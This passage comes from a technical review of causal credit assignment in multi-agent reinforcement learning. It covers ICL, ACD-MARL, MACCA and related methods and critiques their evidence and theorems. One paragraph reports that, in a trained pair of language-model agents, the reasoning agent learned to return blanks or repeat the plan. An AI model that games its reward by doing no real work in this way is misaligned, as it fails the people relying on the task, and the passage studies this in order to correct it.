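The bonus for winning a StarCraft battle is an exception. All agents get it, because dead units see nothing but may have helped to win.

None of this involves a Granger test. ICL does not fit $g_r$, compare forecasts or compute $F$. The designers know that captures happen at close range, and they supply that causal relation as a condition for the program to check. In the terms of the previous section, the rules are structural knowledge about the reward function, and the method estimates no causal effect at all. If a rule is wrong, no amount of play will correct it. (The same researchers also trained a network to find the links from recorded play, with these rules as the answer key.)

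Agents receive a penalty of 0.01 per step in Predator-Prey and 0.1 in Lumberjacks. Because the rules as written require a positive reward, they set $c_i$ to 0 on those steps, which removes the penalties. Agents therefore have less reason to hurry, although discounting still makes early captures worth more.

### Results from 2023

Pina and colleagues compared ICL with independent deep Q-learning, which is the same learner without the causality factor, and with QMIX, which uses the full state during training and shares one policy network among all agents. In ICL and independent deep Q-learning, each agent has its own network. The researchers trained each method in six independent runs per environment.

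| Environment | ICL | Independent deep Q-learning | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | Solves the task soonest | Solves it, slightly below the others | Solves it, later than ICL |
| Lumberjacks | Slower than QMIX, but reaches the same reward | Fails to reach a good reward | Solves it easily |
| StarCraft 3m | Solves the task soonest | Solves it, slightly below the others | Solves it, later than ICL |
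| StarCraft 5m | Rises fastest, then stays near the best level | Varies heavily | Rises more slowly than ICL |

Lumberjacks is the most convincing case. Independent deep Q-learning failed there and ICL succeeded, and the factor is the only difference between the two methods.

The researchers also looked at how evenly the agents took part. In 50 episodes of Predator-Prey, the ICL team caught more prey and spread the captures more evenly over its four agents. Shots were also more evenly spread with ICL in both StarCraft maps, although some agents of the ordinary team fired more often than any ICL agent. In Lumberjacks, the ICL agents stayed much closer together. These comparisons used selected trained policies, and the Lumberjacks one covers a single episode. They are also not fully independent of the method, because the Lumberjacks rule rewards an agent only when it has enough teammates in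 view. Agents trained on that rule would bunch together whether or not this helped to fell trees.

A bigger problem is that ICL had information that its competitors lacked. From a rule such as "reward an agent only when a prey is in view", an agent can learn which parts of the map matter. Agents that spend time near prey will sooner or later take part in a capture, even if earlier rewards went to the wrong agents. So the gains may come from accurate credit or from a hint about where to be, and the experiments cannot separate the two. Separating them would require giving the ordinary learners the same hint in another form, such as a small bonus for keeping prey in view.

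### The case for the method, and where it breaks

ICL's main advantage is that it needs no central information. Each agent computes its factor from the team reward and its own observation, so a robot could keep learning where no server collects the other agents' observations. The rule takes almost no computation to evaluate, and an agent can use it from the first episode.

*Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023), a short paper that introduced the method on the two grid worlds, argues that a factor wrongly set to 1 only returns the agent to ordinary independent learning. A factor wrongly set to 0 does more harm, because it withholds a reward that the agent earned.

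Giving agents credit only for what they observe can harm a team that needs one agent to block an exit. Suppose the Predator-Prey grid has walls, and agent 3 stands in the only open doorway. The prey runs towards the door, finds it blocked, turns back and meets agents 1 and 2 in the next room. The capture always succeeds while agent 3 guards the door, but only 20% of the time if agent 3 leaves to join the chase. Ignoring discounting and step penalties, an ordinary independent learner would estimate a value of 5 for guarding the door and 1 for leaving it, so it would stay. Under ICL, guarding has a value of 0 because agent 3 can't see the prey at the moment of capture. Leaving still has a value of 1 because agent 3 then sees the prey in the successful captures. The ICL agent therefore leaves the door, and the team's success rate falls from 100% to 20%.

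The rule fails here because it looks back only one step. *Causal Policy Gradient for Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation* (2023) reports a similar failure with a single agent in a small grid world. The agent had to choose the right arm movement at the start of the episode but got its reward at the end. The algorithm missed this link and learned a suboptimal policy with a one-step window, but found the link with a five-step window. A longer window in ICL would credit the blocker, which saw the prey turn back a few steps earlier, but it would also credit every agent that the prey had recently run past.

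The rule gives bystanders too much credit. If agents 1 and 2 catch a prey while agent 4 stands within sight a few cells away, agent 4's factor is 1 and it receives the full reward of 5. The rule does not depend on actions, so agent 4 would get the same reward for chasing the prey, standing still or walking in a circle. ICL discourages agents from staying far from the prey, but an agent that is lazy within sight of it is rewarded as before. The StarCraft rule has the same weakness. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets every unit's sight range to 9 and shooting range to 6. More than half of the area a unit can see is therefore beyond its shooting range, yet the unit is still rewarded when its teammates hit an enemy there.

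The argument that such errors only restore independent learning holds for a single update. It can fail when the agent compares two actions, because the factor may be wrongly 1 after one and correctly 0 after the other. This could happen in Predator-Prey, which has four agents and two prey. In this example, agents 1 and 2 hunt the first prey and catch it 90% of the time without help. Agent 3 is waiting next to the second prey and cannot catch it alone. Agent 4 can either watch the first hunt or join agent 3, and together agents 3 and 4 catch the second prey half of the time. The two hunts are out of sight of each other.

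| Agent 4's choice | Expected captures by the team | Value for an ordinary independent learner | Value under ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the first hunt | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Joins agent 3 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 2.5 |

The ordinary learner receives the reward for the first hunt whether it stays or leaves, so that reward cancels out of the comparison and the learner correctly prefers to help. The ICL agent loses the reward if it leaves, so it stays and watches. The factor correctly gave agent 4 no credit for the first hunt while it was away, but wrongly gave it credit while it watched. That error made the agent lazier than ordinary independent learning would have.

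In the four environments of 2023, an agent that can see the target can usually walk over and help, so the agents that see the target are mostly the ones that are useful. The rules would suit a game with scouts, guards or decoys much less well.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Pina and colleagues state a theorem that the causality factor preserves the convergence of Q-learning. Their proof splits the update into two cases. If $c_i = 1$, the agent makes the ordinary update, and if $c_i = 0$, it makes the same update with a reward of zero. Since the factor is always 0 or 1, they conclude that the modified values converge to a local optimum, as the unmodified ones would.

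Even if we accept this, the theorem shows only that learning converges, not that it converges to the team's best policy or to one as good as the agents would have found without the factor. An ICL agent maximises the sum of $c_i r$, and the policy that does this can differ from the one that maximises the sum of $r$. In the doorway example, the values converge to 0 for guarding and 1 for leaving, and the resulting policy loses four captures out of five.

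The theorem assumes that $c_i$ correctly reflects Granger causality, but no step of the proof depends on this. The proof would also work for a factor that is always 0, in which case all values would converge to zero and the agents would learn nothing.

The proof also assumes that an ordinary independent learner converges. The standard guarantee for Q-learning requires an environment whose behaviour does not change, and learning teammates violate that condition. An agent's factor can also keep switching as teammates change where they hunt. The theorem is probably best read as a modest claim that multiplying rewards by 0 or 1 adds no new source of instability to a single Q-learner in a fixed environment.

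### What changed afterwards

Later in 2023 the same researchers replaced the definition and kept the method. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) motivates the factor with transfer entropy:

$$T_{O\to R} = H(R_t \mid R_t^-) - H(R_t \mid R_t^-, O_t^-)$$

$H$ is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the superscript minus marks past values. The difference is how much past observations reduce uncertainty about the reward. For Gaussian variables, transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent, and both give misleading results when there is a hidden common cause. In practice, the factor still comes from a hand-written rule, and writing it requires prior knowledge of the environment, as acknowledged in the paper.

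The new rule is better, though. In the warehouse task, four agents carry boxes to a dropping station, and each box needs two carriers. An agent's observation includes a flag that is on while it carries a box, and $c_i$ is 1 if the team reward is positive and the flag was on just before or at the moment of the reward. The flag records something the agent is doing, so an idle agent gets no reward. ICL earned a much higher reward than independent deep Q-learning over six runs. In the episode chosen for closer study, one of the Q-learning agents carried almost no boxes, while the ICL agents shared the work about equally. The rule still makes some errors, because two pairs can be carrying boxes at once, and when one pair delivers, the other is rewarded too, even though it is still on its way.

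Other researchers focused on what an agent's actions change rather than what it sees. *Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) defines a fully lazy agent by the causal effect of its actions on external states, the parts of the environment outside the agents themselves, and calculates this effect with interventions. By that definition, the spectator behind the glass wall is lazy, even if its observations predict the reward well, and the blocker in the doorway is not.

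*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) uses a graph of which agents can influence which others over time. If agent $j$ cannot influence agent $i$'s reward, that reward does not contribute to agent $j$'s learning. The graph can follow influence over many steps, whereas ICL's window is one step. However, the method needs a separate local reward for each agent, which a team with one shared reward does not have.

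It is less clear how far agents can get with only local information. In *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Causal Discovery And Inference*, Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli (2025) had each agent learn a small causal model from its own observations, actions and rewards, and use it to filter out unpromising actions. Over ten runs, this helped independent Q-learners when each agent had its own goal to reach. When the agents had to move as a flock or let each other through a narrow hallway, it did not help and sometimes hurt. The researchers suspect that most of the failures arose because each agent modelled the environment in isolation while its teammates kept changing.

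Lazy agents have also turned up in teams of language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a pair in which one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning, with a reward only for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or repeated the plan, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Part of the cause was that the training objective divided by the number of turns, which favoured short exchanges. Removing that term helped but did not solve the problem, so the researchers also estimate the influence of each step by deleting it from the conversation and measuring how the probability of the next output changes, averaged over steps with similar meaning. Both agents can read the whole conversation, so a rule based on what they had in view would give them equal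 credit, whereas the deletion test can distinguish their contributions. A step may strongly influence the next one and still lead to a wrong answer, so the method combines this measure with the reward for the outcome.

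## Learning the links between observations and reward from recorded play

ICL works only if someone can write its rules, and a designer who knows which observations matter for the reward has already solved much of the attribution problem. Causal discovery tries to infer a causal graph from data instead. The graph would have an arrow from an agent's observations to the team reward if that agent helped to earn it, and these arrows would supply the causality factors. The same researchers tried this, using a general method for time series, in the paper where they tested ICL on four games.

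### One model for many graphs

Most methods for finding causal links in time series fit a new model to every sample that has its own causal graph. Löwe, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Amortized Causal Discovery*, train one model on many samples instead. They give the example of recordings from different groups of neurons. The wiring differs between groups, but connected neurons influence each other in the same way everywhere, so each recording helps in interpreting the others. Formally, sample $s$ has its own graph $\mathcal{G}_s$, and a single function $g$ produces the next values in every sample:

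$$x_s^{t+1} = g(x_s^{\le t}, \mathcal{G}_s) + \varepsilon_s^{t+1}$$

The model has two parts. The encoder is a neural network that takes a whole sample and outputs, for each ordered pair of series $(i,j)$, the probability of an arrow from $i$ to $j$. The decoder forecasts the next step, using a graph drawn from those probabilities:

$$\hat{x}_j^{t+1} = x_j^t + f_v\Bigl(\sum_{i\neq j} z_{ij}\, f_e(x_i^t,x_j^t),\; x_j^t\Bigr)$$

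Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the graph has an arrow from $i$ to $j$ and 0 if not. The network $f_e$ computes the influence of one series on another, and $f_v$ turns the summed influences into a change in series $j$. If $z_{ij}=0$, the forecast of $j$ cannot depend on $i$, which matches the definition of $i$ not Granger-causing $j$.

The encoder never receives the true graph. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = E_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr]$$

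where $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution over graphs. The first term is high when the decoder forecasts well. If series 2 really pushes series 1 and the encoder leaves out the arrow, the forecasts of series 1 get worse, so training raises the arrow's probability. (During training, $z_{ij}$ takes values between 0 and 1, because a hard choice would give the encoder no gradient to learn from.) The second term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's probabilities move away from a prior $p(z)$ fixed in advance.

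Löwe and colleagues scored the method by the probability that it ranks a real arrow above a missing one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It scored 0.952 on simulated systems of five coupled oscillators, where the best of six older methods scored 0.647, and 0.999 on particles connected by springs. On simulated brain scans, the method lost its main advantage because all samples shared one graph. It scored 0.688, while a simple measure of mutual information scored 0.728.

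A learned arrow represents a real cause only under several assumptions. Causes must come at least one step before their effects, the arrows must stay the same throughout a sample, all samples must share the same dynamics $g$, and there must be no hidden confounders. When the researchers hid one particle and did not account for it, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.946. Adding a variable to represent the hidden particle raised it to 0.979. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumptions about arrows and shared dynamics in practice, and that all their tests used simulated data.

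### From particles to teams

Pina and colleagues call their adaptation ACD-MARL. It works as follows:

1. Save successful episodes, in which the team solves the task. With $N$ agents, each episode gives $N$ series of observations and one series of team rewards, 60 to 100 steps long.
2. Smooth the series with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which replaces each value with that of a polynomial fitted to the values around it. Then normalise the rewards.
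3. Train the encoder and decoder on these episodes. The decoder is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps.
4. For each episode, have the encoder output an $(N+1)\times(N+1)$ matrix of zeros and ones. Row $i$, column $j$ contains a 1 if there is an arrow from series $i$ to series $j$.
5. Read off the last column, which contains the arrows into the reward. Its entry in row $i$ is the causality factor $c_i$.

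For four agents, the matrix might look like this, with dots for entries that don't matter here:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1\\ \cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&1\\ \cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&0\\ \cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&0\\ \cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\end{pmatrix}$$

Agents 1 and 2 would receive the team reward, and agents 3 and 4 would learn as if it were zero.

The encoder needs the observations of all agents, because its predictions were inaccurate when it had only local observations. ACD-MARL therefore lacks the main advantage of ICL, which is that each agent can compute its factor alone.

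The smoothing is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that causes come first, because it blurs the order of events that the method uses to tell causes from effects. In a 100-step episode, the filter's window covers 49 steps. A Savitzky–Golay filter normally centres its window, so the smoothed reward starts to change before the capture that produced it, and the smoothed observations include information from later steps.

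### Agreement with the hand-written rules

Pina and colleagues tested the learned factors against their own hand-written rules, which they treat as the ground truth. The last column below is derived from their figures.

| Environment | Agreement | False positives | False negatives | Highest possible score for always outputting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 68% | 29% | 3% | 71% |
| Lumberjacks | 67% | 28% | 5% | 72% |
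| StarCraft 3m | 95% | 4% | 1% | 96% |
| StarCraft 5m | 87% | 12% | 1% | 88% |

The researchers conclude that causal links between observations and reward exist in team play and that the method can find them. But they do not report how often the rule itself outputs 1. A false positive can occur only where the rule outputs 0, so in Predator-Prey the rule must have output 0 in at least 29% of cases and 1 in at most 71%. A program that always outputs 1 could have scored up to 71% without looking at any data, and it would turn ACD-MARL back into ordinary independent learning. In all four environments, the corresponding upper limit is higher than the trained network's score.

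If the base rate was low, a program that always outputs 0 would have done well instead. In Predator-Prey, the network beats both always answering 0 and always answering 1 only if the rule outputs 1 in 32% to 68% of cases. Even then, the network would give the agent the reward in 43% to 91% of the cases where the rule withholds it, which are the cases that matter for lazy agents. On the StarCraft maps, the network beats both constant answers over a much wider range of base rates. But in a won battle on a small map, nearly every unit probably sees an enemy take a hit at some point, so the base rate there could be close to its upper limit.

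The training objective may explain why most errors are false positives, since an extra arrow gives the decoder more information to forecast with. A prior that favours fewer arrows would offset this, but Pina and colleagues used a uniform prior, which penalises an arrow no more than its absence.

Agreement with the rules would be weak evidence even if the base rate were known, because the rules reflect the designers' judgement, not a measured effect. A network that matched them perfectly would also reward a bystander who watches a capture. If a network correctly credited an agent for blocking a doorway out of sight of the prey, that would be scored as a false positive. A better test would replace an agent's actions in the simulator and measure the change in team reward.

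### What successful episodes leave out

Training only on successful episodes removes much of the evidence about which agents mattered. In the attack example, every successful episode in the log has three attacks and a reward of 1, so there is no way to tell from the log that agent 3's attack was irrelevant. In longer games, the model can still learn from timing within an episode, such as that captures tend to follow the sight of prey, but it sees no episodes in which the team failed because an agent was missing.

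Looking only at successes can also make independent choices look related, as looking only at failures did in the attack example. If help from either of two agents is enough for the team to succeed, then in every success where one did not help, the other did.

### One graph for a whole episode

The hand-written rule gives each agent a factor at every step, while the encoder gives each agent one factor for the whole episode. Suppose agent 4 helps with the first capture and idles during the second. A factor of 1 rewards it for both captures, and a factor of 0 removes the reward it earned for the first. Pina and colleagues do not explain how they compared one factor per episode with a rule that can change at every step.

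The method also fits the problem poorly in a deeper way, because the graph of possible influences on the reward is the same in every episode. The particle samples had different graphs, since a spring connected two particles in one sample and not in another. Episodes of the same game all have the same rules, and any agent could take part in a capture in each of them. The agents that actually contributed vary between episodes, but a graph of possible influences does not contain that information.

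The assumption of shared dynamics is doubtful too. The decoder predicts the agents' observations as well as the reward, and those observations depend on how the agents move. The function $g$, which all episodes are supposed to share, therefore changes as the policies change during training.

### Changes in the agents' behaviour

The learned factors changed what the agents learned. Pina and colleagues tested this on sparser versions of the games, with one prey for five agents to hunt, one tree to fell, or one StarCraft enemy. Over 300 episodes, the ACD-MARL agents shared captures and tree-felling more evenly than ordinary independent Q-learners did. In StarCraft, all five ACD-MARL units fired, compared with only two of the five ordinary learners. ACD-MARL reached the best possible win rate on this map, while QMIX failed to learn it consistently over three runs.

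However, these games often do not need every agent. If two units can beat the only enemy, three idle units may not hurt the team. Pina and colleagues argue that agents which learn to take part anyway will be more useful in harder tasks later. That may be true, but evenly spread work does not show that the credit was accurate. It is also unclear how much the learned graph contributed, because the comparison lacks controls that use the hand-written rule in the same sparse games or random factors with the same share of ones. In their later warehouse paper, Pina and colleagues went back to a hand-written rule and left general causal discovery for future work.

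### Filtering actions with a learned causal model

In a 2025 roadmap study, Briglia and colleagues tested causal discovery more broadly. They used each agent's causal model to filter its actions rather than to divide the reward.

The researchers first used a random policy to collect 500,000 to 1,000,000 samples per task. They then ran the PC algorithm separately for each agent. This algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are independent when some set of other variables is held fixed. It then gives a direction to the remaining links where the pattern of independences allows. The researchers also required that the reward not cause any other variable. They sorted each continuous observation into 10 bins because using the continuous values would have taken too much computation.

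During training, the model predicts the reward under $do(a)$ for every available action, given the agent's current observation. It removes actions that score below the 25th percentile, and if any score above the 75th, it keeps only those.

The researchers added this filter to independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX, with 10 runs for each combination.

| Task | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
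| Navigation: each agent reaches its own goal | Better | Agents get closer to their goals, with no clear overall gain | No clear gain |
| Flocking: agents circle a target as a group | No gain or worse | Better | Better, with fewer collisions |
| Give-way: agents pass each other in a narrow hallway | Worse | Better | Better |

The unmodified algorithms already earned close to the best possible reward, which left little room for improvement. Briglia and colleagues suspect that most of the failures occurred because each agent learned its causal model in isolation. That would explain the poor results of independent Q-learning in the two cooperative tasks, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the VDN and QMIX agents also learned their causal models in isolation and still improved. Perhaps the coordination that those algorithms provide made up for what the causal models missed.

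The random policy is another likely weakness. Random actions have no confounders, which makes their effects easier to estimate. But two agents moving at random will rarely let each other through a hallway, so the data contain few examples of the cooperation the task requires. The researchers note that a random policy may not produce informative data.

It is also unclear whether the gains came from correct causal knowledge. The researchers chose the settings using a score between 0 and 1, calculated by multiplying four measures. Two compared the learned graph with a reference graph, and two compared predicted with recorded rewards. The best settings scored 0.146 in navigation, 0.444 in flocking and 0.0 in give-way. These scores are rough, because one very poor measure can reduce the product to zero and the reference graph was itself produced by running the PC algorithm on finer data. Still,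 VDN and QMIX improved in give-way with a causal model that scored zero. Having fewer actions to choose from may have helped them regardless of the graph's accuracy.

### Learning the graph by experiment

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) uses interventions to choose between the several graphs that observation alone often leaves possible.

Few experiments may be needed in principle. *DODO* (2025), a method in which an agent learns causal structure from a limited number of interventions, cites a result that at most $N-1$ experiments are needed to recover a causal graph over $N$ variables. The result assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that each experiment can set one variable perfectly. The attack example has four variables, so three experiments would be enough. Fifty episodes of forcing agent 3 to attack and fifty of forcing it to hold back would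 usually be enough to tell whether its attack or agent 1's causes the reward.

Observations are harder to force than actions, because an experimenter cannot make an agent see prey without changing the game. This is a reason to include actions in the graph, as *MACIE* (2025) does along with the state and the outcome. It learns the graph from past interactions, fits an equation for each variable and simulates interventions. But a simulated intervention adds no new evidence. If agent 3 had always copied agent 1, the simulation would credit whichever agent the learned graph happened to connect to the reward.

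Small random changes to behaviour are a less disruptive alternative to forcing an action. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) deals with recorded teams whose hidden intentions affect both their actions and what happens next. It adds controlled variation to the behavioural data, which it calls a stochastic soft intervention. Adding noise to an action reveals something about the action's effects only if the noise is added before the environment responds, because the outcome in a finished log resulted from the original action.

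The ordinary exploration of learning agents already provides some of this variation, and *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* uses it to learn which agents affect one another. The method trains one network to guess agent $j$'s action from $j$'s state, and another that also sees agent $i$'s state before and after the action. It draws an arrow from $j$ to $i$ if the extra information reduces the uncertainty enough:

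$$\frac{H(A^j \mid s^i,s^j,s^{i\prime})}{H(A^j \mid s^j)} < 0.9$$

If agent $j$ pushes agent $i$ half the time, agent $i$'s new position reveals whether it was pushed, and the ratio falls towards zero. If agent $j$ always does the same thing in a given state, the overlap condition fails, both uncertainties are zero, and the test is useless.

The graph can change from state to state, which avoids the problem of using one graph per episode. But the bystander problem returns, because agent $i$ may see agent $j$ move. Agent $i$'s new observation then reveals $j$'s action even if that action had no effect on $i$. To reduce such false arrows, the method first trains an encoder to keep only the information relevant to $i$'s own actions.

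In a food-gathering game, the researchers compared learned graphs with random ones and with a hand-written rule that connects agents at most two cells apart. ACD-MARL lacked controls of this kind. The learned graphs did almost as well as the rule. Independent policy learners scored 0.89 with a learned graph, 0.66 when each agent received only its own reward, and 0.68 when all received the total. The learned graphs brought no improvement on SMAClite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark. These results show that a network can learn influence between agents from play, although the method still needs a separate reward for each agent.

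### Finding the cause of a failed run

Researchers have also applied causal discovery to teams of language models, where the usual question is which agent, and which step, made a run fail. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such teams, describes causal discovery as one way to search execution logs for the causes of a failure.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, learn a graph over the steps of a failed run. Their algorithm summarises the task, the agents' settings and the course of the run in a context vector, then tests for links between steps while holding that context fixed. This is meant to remove confounders such as task difficulty, which can make several agents perform badly at once. Without the context, accuracy in finding the decisive step fell by 13.9 percentage points.

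Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The table compares the causal method with the best result from several ways of prompting a language model to judge the log.

| Systems | Decisive step: causal method | Decisive step: best language-model judge | Responsible agent: causal method | Responsible agent: best language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated | 36.2% | 25.5% | 48.5% | 54.3% |
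| Hand-built | 18.2% | 7.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

The causal method was clearly better at finding the step but not at finding the agent, which is the task closest to credit assignment. Like the hand-written rules in ACD-MARL, the annotations are judgements rather than measured effects.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether acting on the diagnosis helped. They took 50 failed runs, had a language model repair the step the method identified, and ran the task again from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% with a random change. This is better evidence than agreement with annotators because it measures the effect of changing a step. But the random change is a weak control. Repairs guided by a language-model judge would have shown how much of the improvement came from the causal analysis and how much from having any plausible diagnosis.

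## Splitting the team reward into hidden individual rewards

A causality factor gives each agent either the whole team reward or none of it. If one robot carries nine boxes and its teammate carries one, both get a factor of 1 and learn from the same reward. A finer approach uses the additive reward assumption that the team reward is the sum of individual rewards, one per agent. The individual rewards are hidden, but a model might recover them from enough examples of the sum.

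In *MACCA* (Multi-Agent Causal Credit Assignment), Wang, Du and colleagues (2023) built a method on this assumption for offline learning, in which agents learn only from a fixed dataset of recorded play. Wang and colleagues published a journal version in 2025.

### The model

MACCA describes the game with a dynamic Bayesian network, a causal graph whose variables repeat at every time step. The variables are the components of every agent's state and action, the hidden individual rewards, and the team reward. Arrows run from states and actions to individual rewards, and from each individual reward to the team reward:

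$$r^i_t = f\bigl(c^{i,s}\odot s_t,\; c^{i,a}\odot a_t,\; i,\; \varepsilon_{i,t}\bigr), \qquad R_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r^i_t$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the joint state and joint action of all $N$ agents, $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is random noise, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors $c^{i,s}$ and $c^{i,a}$ are causal masks, with a one for each part of the state or action that affects agent $i$'s individual reward and a zero for every other part.

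In Cooperative Navigation, one of the test games, three agents must reach three landmarks without colliding. Each agent has 18 state components and 2 action components. Each agent's masks cover all three agents, so its state mask has 54 entries and its action mask has 6. If agent 1's reward depended only on its own distances to the landmarks, its state mask would have ones at those entries and zeros elsewhere.

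The first equation allows agent 1's reward to depend on what agent 2 does, because the masks cover the whole team. It also allows each agent to have an entirely different reward function, because $f$ takes the agent's number $i$ as an input.

### From recorded play to individual rewards

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded steps, each with its joint state, joint action and team reward.
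2. For each agent, a first network takes the joint state, the joint action and the agent's number, and predicts the two masks. The entries are strengths rather than exact zeros and ones.
3. A second network takes the masks, the state, the action and the agent's number, and outputs an estimate $\hat r^i_t$ of the individual reward.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the loss given below.
5. To calculate the rewards for policy learning, set weak mask entries to zero, using a threshold of 0.1.
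6. Replace the team reward in the batch with $\hat r^i_t$ for agent $i$, and update the agents' policies with an existing offline algorithm.

The loss is

$$L = E\Bigl[\bigl(R_t - \textstyle\sum_i \hat r^i_t\bigr)^2\Bigr] + \lambda_1\sum_i \lVert \hat c^{\,i,s}\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\sum_i \lVert \hat c^{\,i,a}\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error in the sum. The other two are a sparsity penalty that adds up the sizes of all mask entries, so training shrinks entries that improve the forecast too little to offset their penalty. Entries rarely reach exactly zero, so the method also needs a threshold.

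Wang and colleagues combined MACCA with conservative Q-learning, OMAR and ICQ, which are all offline algorithms. An ordinary Q-learner tends to overrate actions missing from its dataset because it can't try them and correct its estimates. Conservative Q-learning therefore lowers the values of such actions. OMAR adds a search for better-coordinated actions to conservative Q-learning, and ICQ also guards against errors about unseen actions. MACCA changes only the reward that these algorithms receive.

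### Results on fixed datasets

The main experiments use three particle worlds, which are simple simulations where agents move in two dimensions. A random policy scores 0, and the expert that generated the best dataset scores 100. The table shows the results for expert data from Cooperative Navigation.

| Method | Rewards available in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OMAR | Team reward | 44.7 ± 46.6 |
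| OMAR with MACCA | Team reward | 111.7 ± 4.3 |
| OMAR with MACCA | True individual rewards, as targets for the reward model | 113.7 ± 2.3 |
| OMAR | True individual rewards | 114.9 ± 2.4 |

MACCA closed nearly all of the gap between learning from the team reward and learning from the true individual rewards. It also made training much more reliable. The OMAR runs averaged 44.7 with a spread of 46.6, which suggests that some learned the task and others hardly learned anything.

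Results on the other datasets also favor MACCA, but less strongly. Across three algorithms, three games and four qualities of data, adding MACCA raised the average score in all 36 comparisons. In Cooperative Navigation with OMAR, the gain was 67 points on expert data but only 6 points, well within the spread between runs, on data from an agent still in training. Wang and colleagues report the comparison with true individual rewards only for the expert data, where MACCA did best.

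The team rewards in these datasets are sums of individual rewards that were then hidden, so the additive assumption holds by construction. The experiment tests whether MACCA can split a sum back into useful individual rewards, but not whether team rewards in other tasks are sums.

The amount of sparsity mattered a lot in Cooperative Navigation:

| Penalty on state masks ($\lambda_1$) | Share of state entries still in use | Final score |
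|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 69.0 |
| 0.007 | 13% | 111.7 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 75.8 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 59.2 |

The state masks learned to emphasise the distances to landmarks and to ignore the communication channel, which this game does not use. That is sensible, but it is better evidence of which kinds of variable matter than of which agents' variables matter. With the best settings, the action masks kept all their entries in use, so they did not select among them.

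Wang and colleagues tested several versions of the graph on a StarCraft map where five units fight six, again with OMAR and expert data.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| OMAR with the team reward | 0.44 |
| MACCA with a fully connected graph (every mask entry is 1) | 0.38 |
| MACCA with one learned graph for all steps, thresholded | 0.50 |
| MACCA with a new graph at each step, no threshold | 0.66 |
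| MACCA with a new graph at each step, thresholded | 0.73 |

These are averages over three random seeds, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.44 means little. The rise to 0.73 is much larger than the reported spread. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model cannot separate the agents' contributions without a learned graph. But the network recalculates the mask from each state and action, so the mask is another learned function that makes the model more flexible as well as sparser. That added flexibility may explain some of the improvement.

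MACCA also did much better than methods based on the Shapley value, which is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the agents could join the team. On the same map, conservative Q-learning won 2% of battles on its own, 10% with one of these methods and 63% with MACCA.

### Many splits fit equally well

Beyond good scores, Wang and colleagues state a stronger result in Proposition 1, that the masks and the function $f$ are identifiable from joint states, joint actions and team rewards. The result assumes faithfulness and the Markov condition, which together mean that the independences in the data are exactly those the causal graph implies.

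A tiny example contradicts the proposition. Two robots each choose whether to carry a box (1) or idle (0), and the team reward is the number of boxes carried, so $R = A_1 + A_2$. All of the following splits fit every possible episode without error:

| Split | $r^1$ | $r^2$ | Mask entries needed | What robot 1 learns | What robot 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own work | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | 2 | Carry | Carry |
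| All to robot 1 | $A_1 + A_2$ | 0 | 2 | Carry | Nothing |
| Swapped | $A_2$ | $A_1$ | 2 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Equal halves | $\tfrac12(A_1+A_2)$ | $\tfrac12(A_1+A_2)$ | 4 | Carry | Carry |
| Reversed | $-A_1$ | $2A_1 + A_2$ | 3 | Idle | Carry |

The last row is the most worrying. The rewards add up perfectly, and robot 1 loses a point whenever it does something useful.

The sparsity penalty removes the last two rows but leaves a three-way tie between the correct split and two bad ones. It can even favour a bad split, for example when each robot's reward also depends on where the boxes are. The correct split then includes the boxes' position in both robots' masks, so the penalty counts it twice. If robot 1 gets the whole reward, the penalty counts it only once. In general, if the correct individual rewards depend on the sets of variables $V_1$ and $V_2$, the correct split needs $|V_1| +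 |V_2|$ mask entries, while giving the whole reward to one robot needs $|V_1 \cup V_2|$, which is never more.

More data would not distinguish the splits, because they all give the same team reward for every state and action. Assuming faithfulness would not help either. The individual rewards are hidden, so all the splits imply the same independences among the observable variables.

The same freedom applies to the state. For any function $g$,

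$$\bigl(r^1 + g(s)\bigr) + \bigl(r^2 - g(s)\bigr) = r^1 + r^2$$

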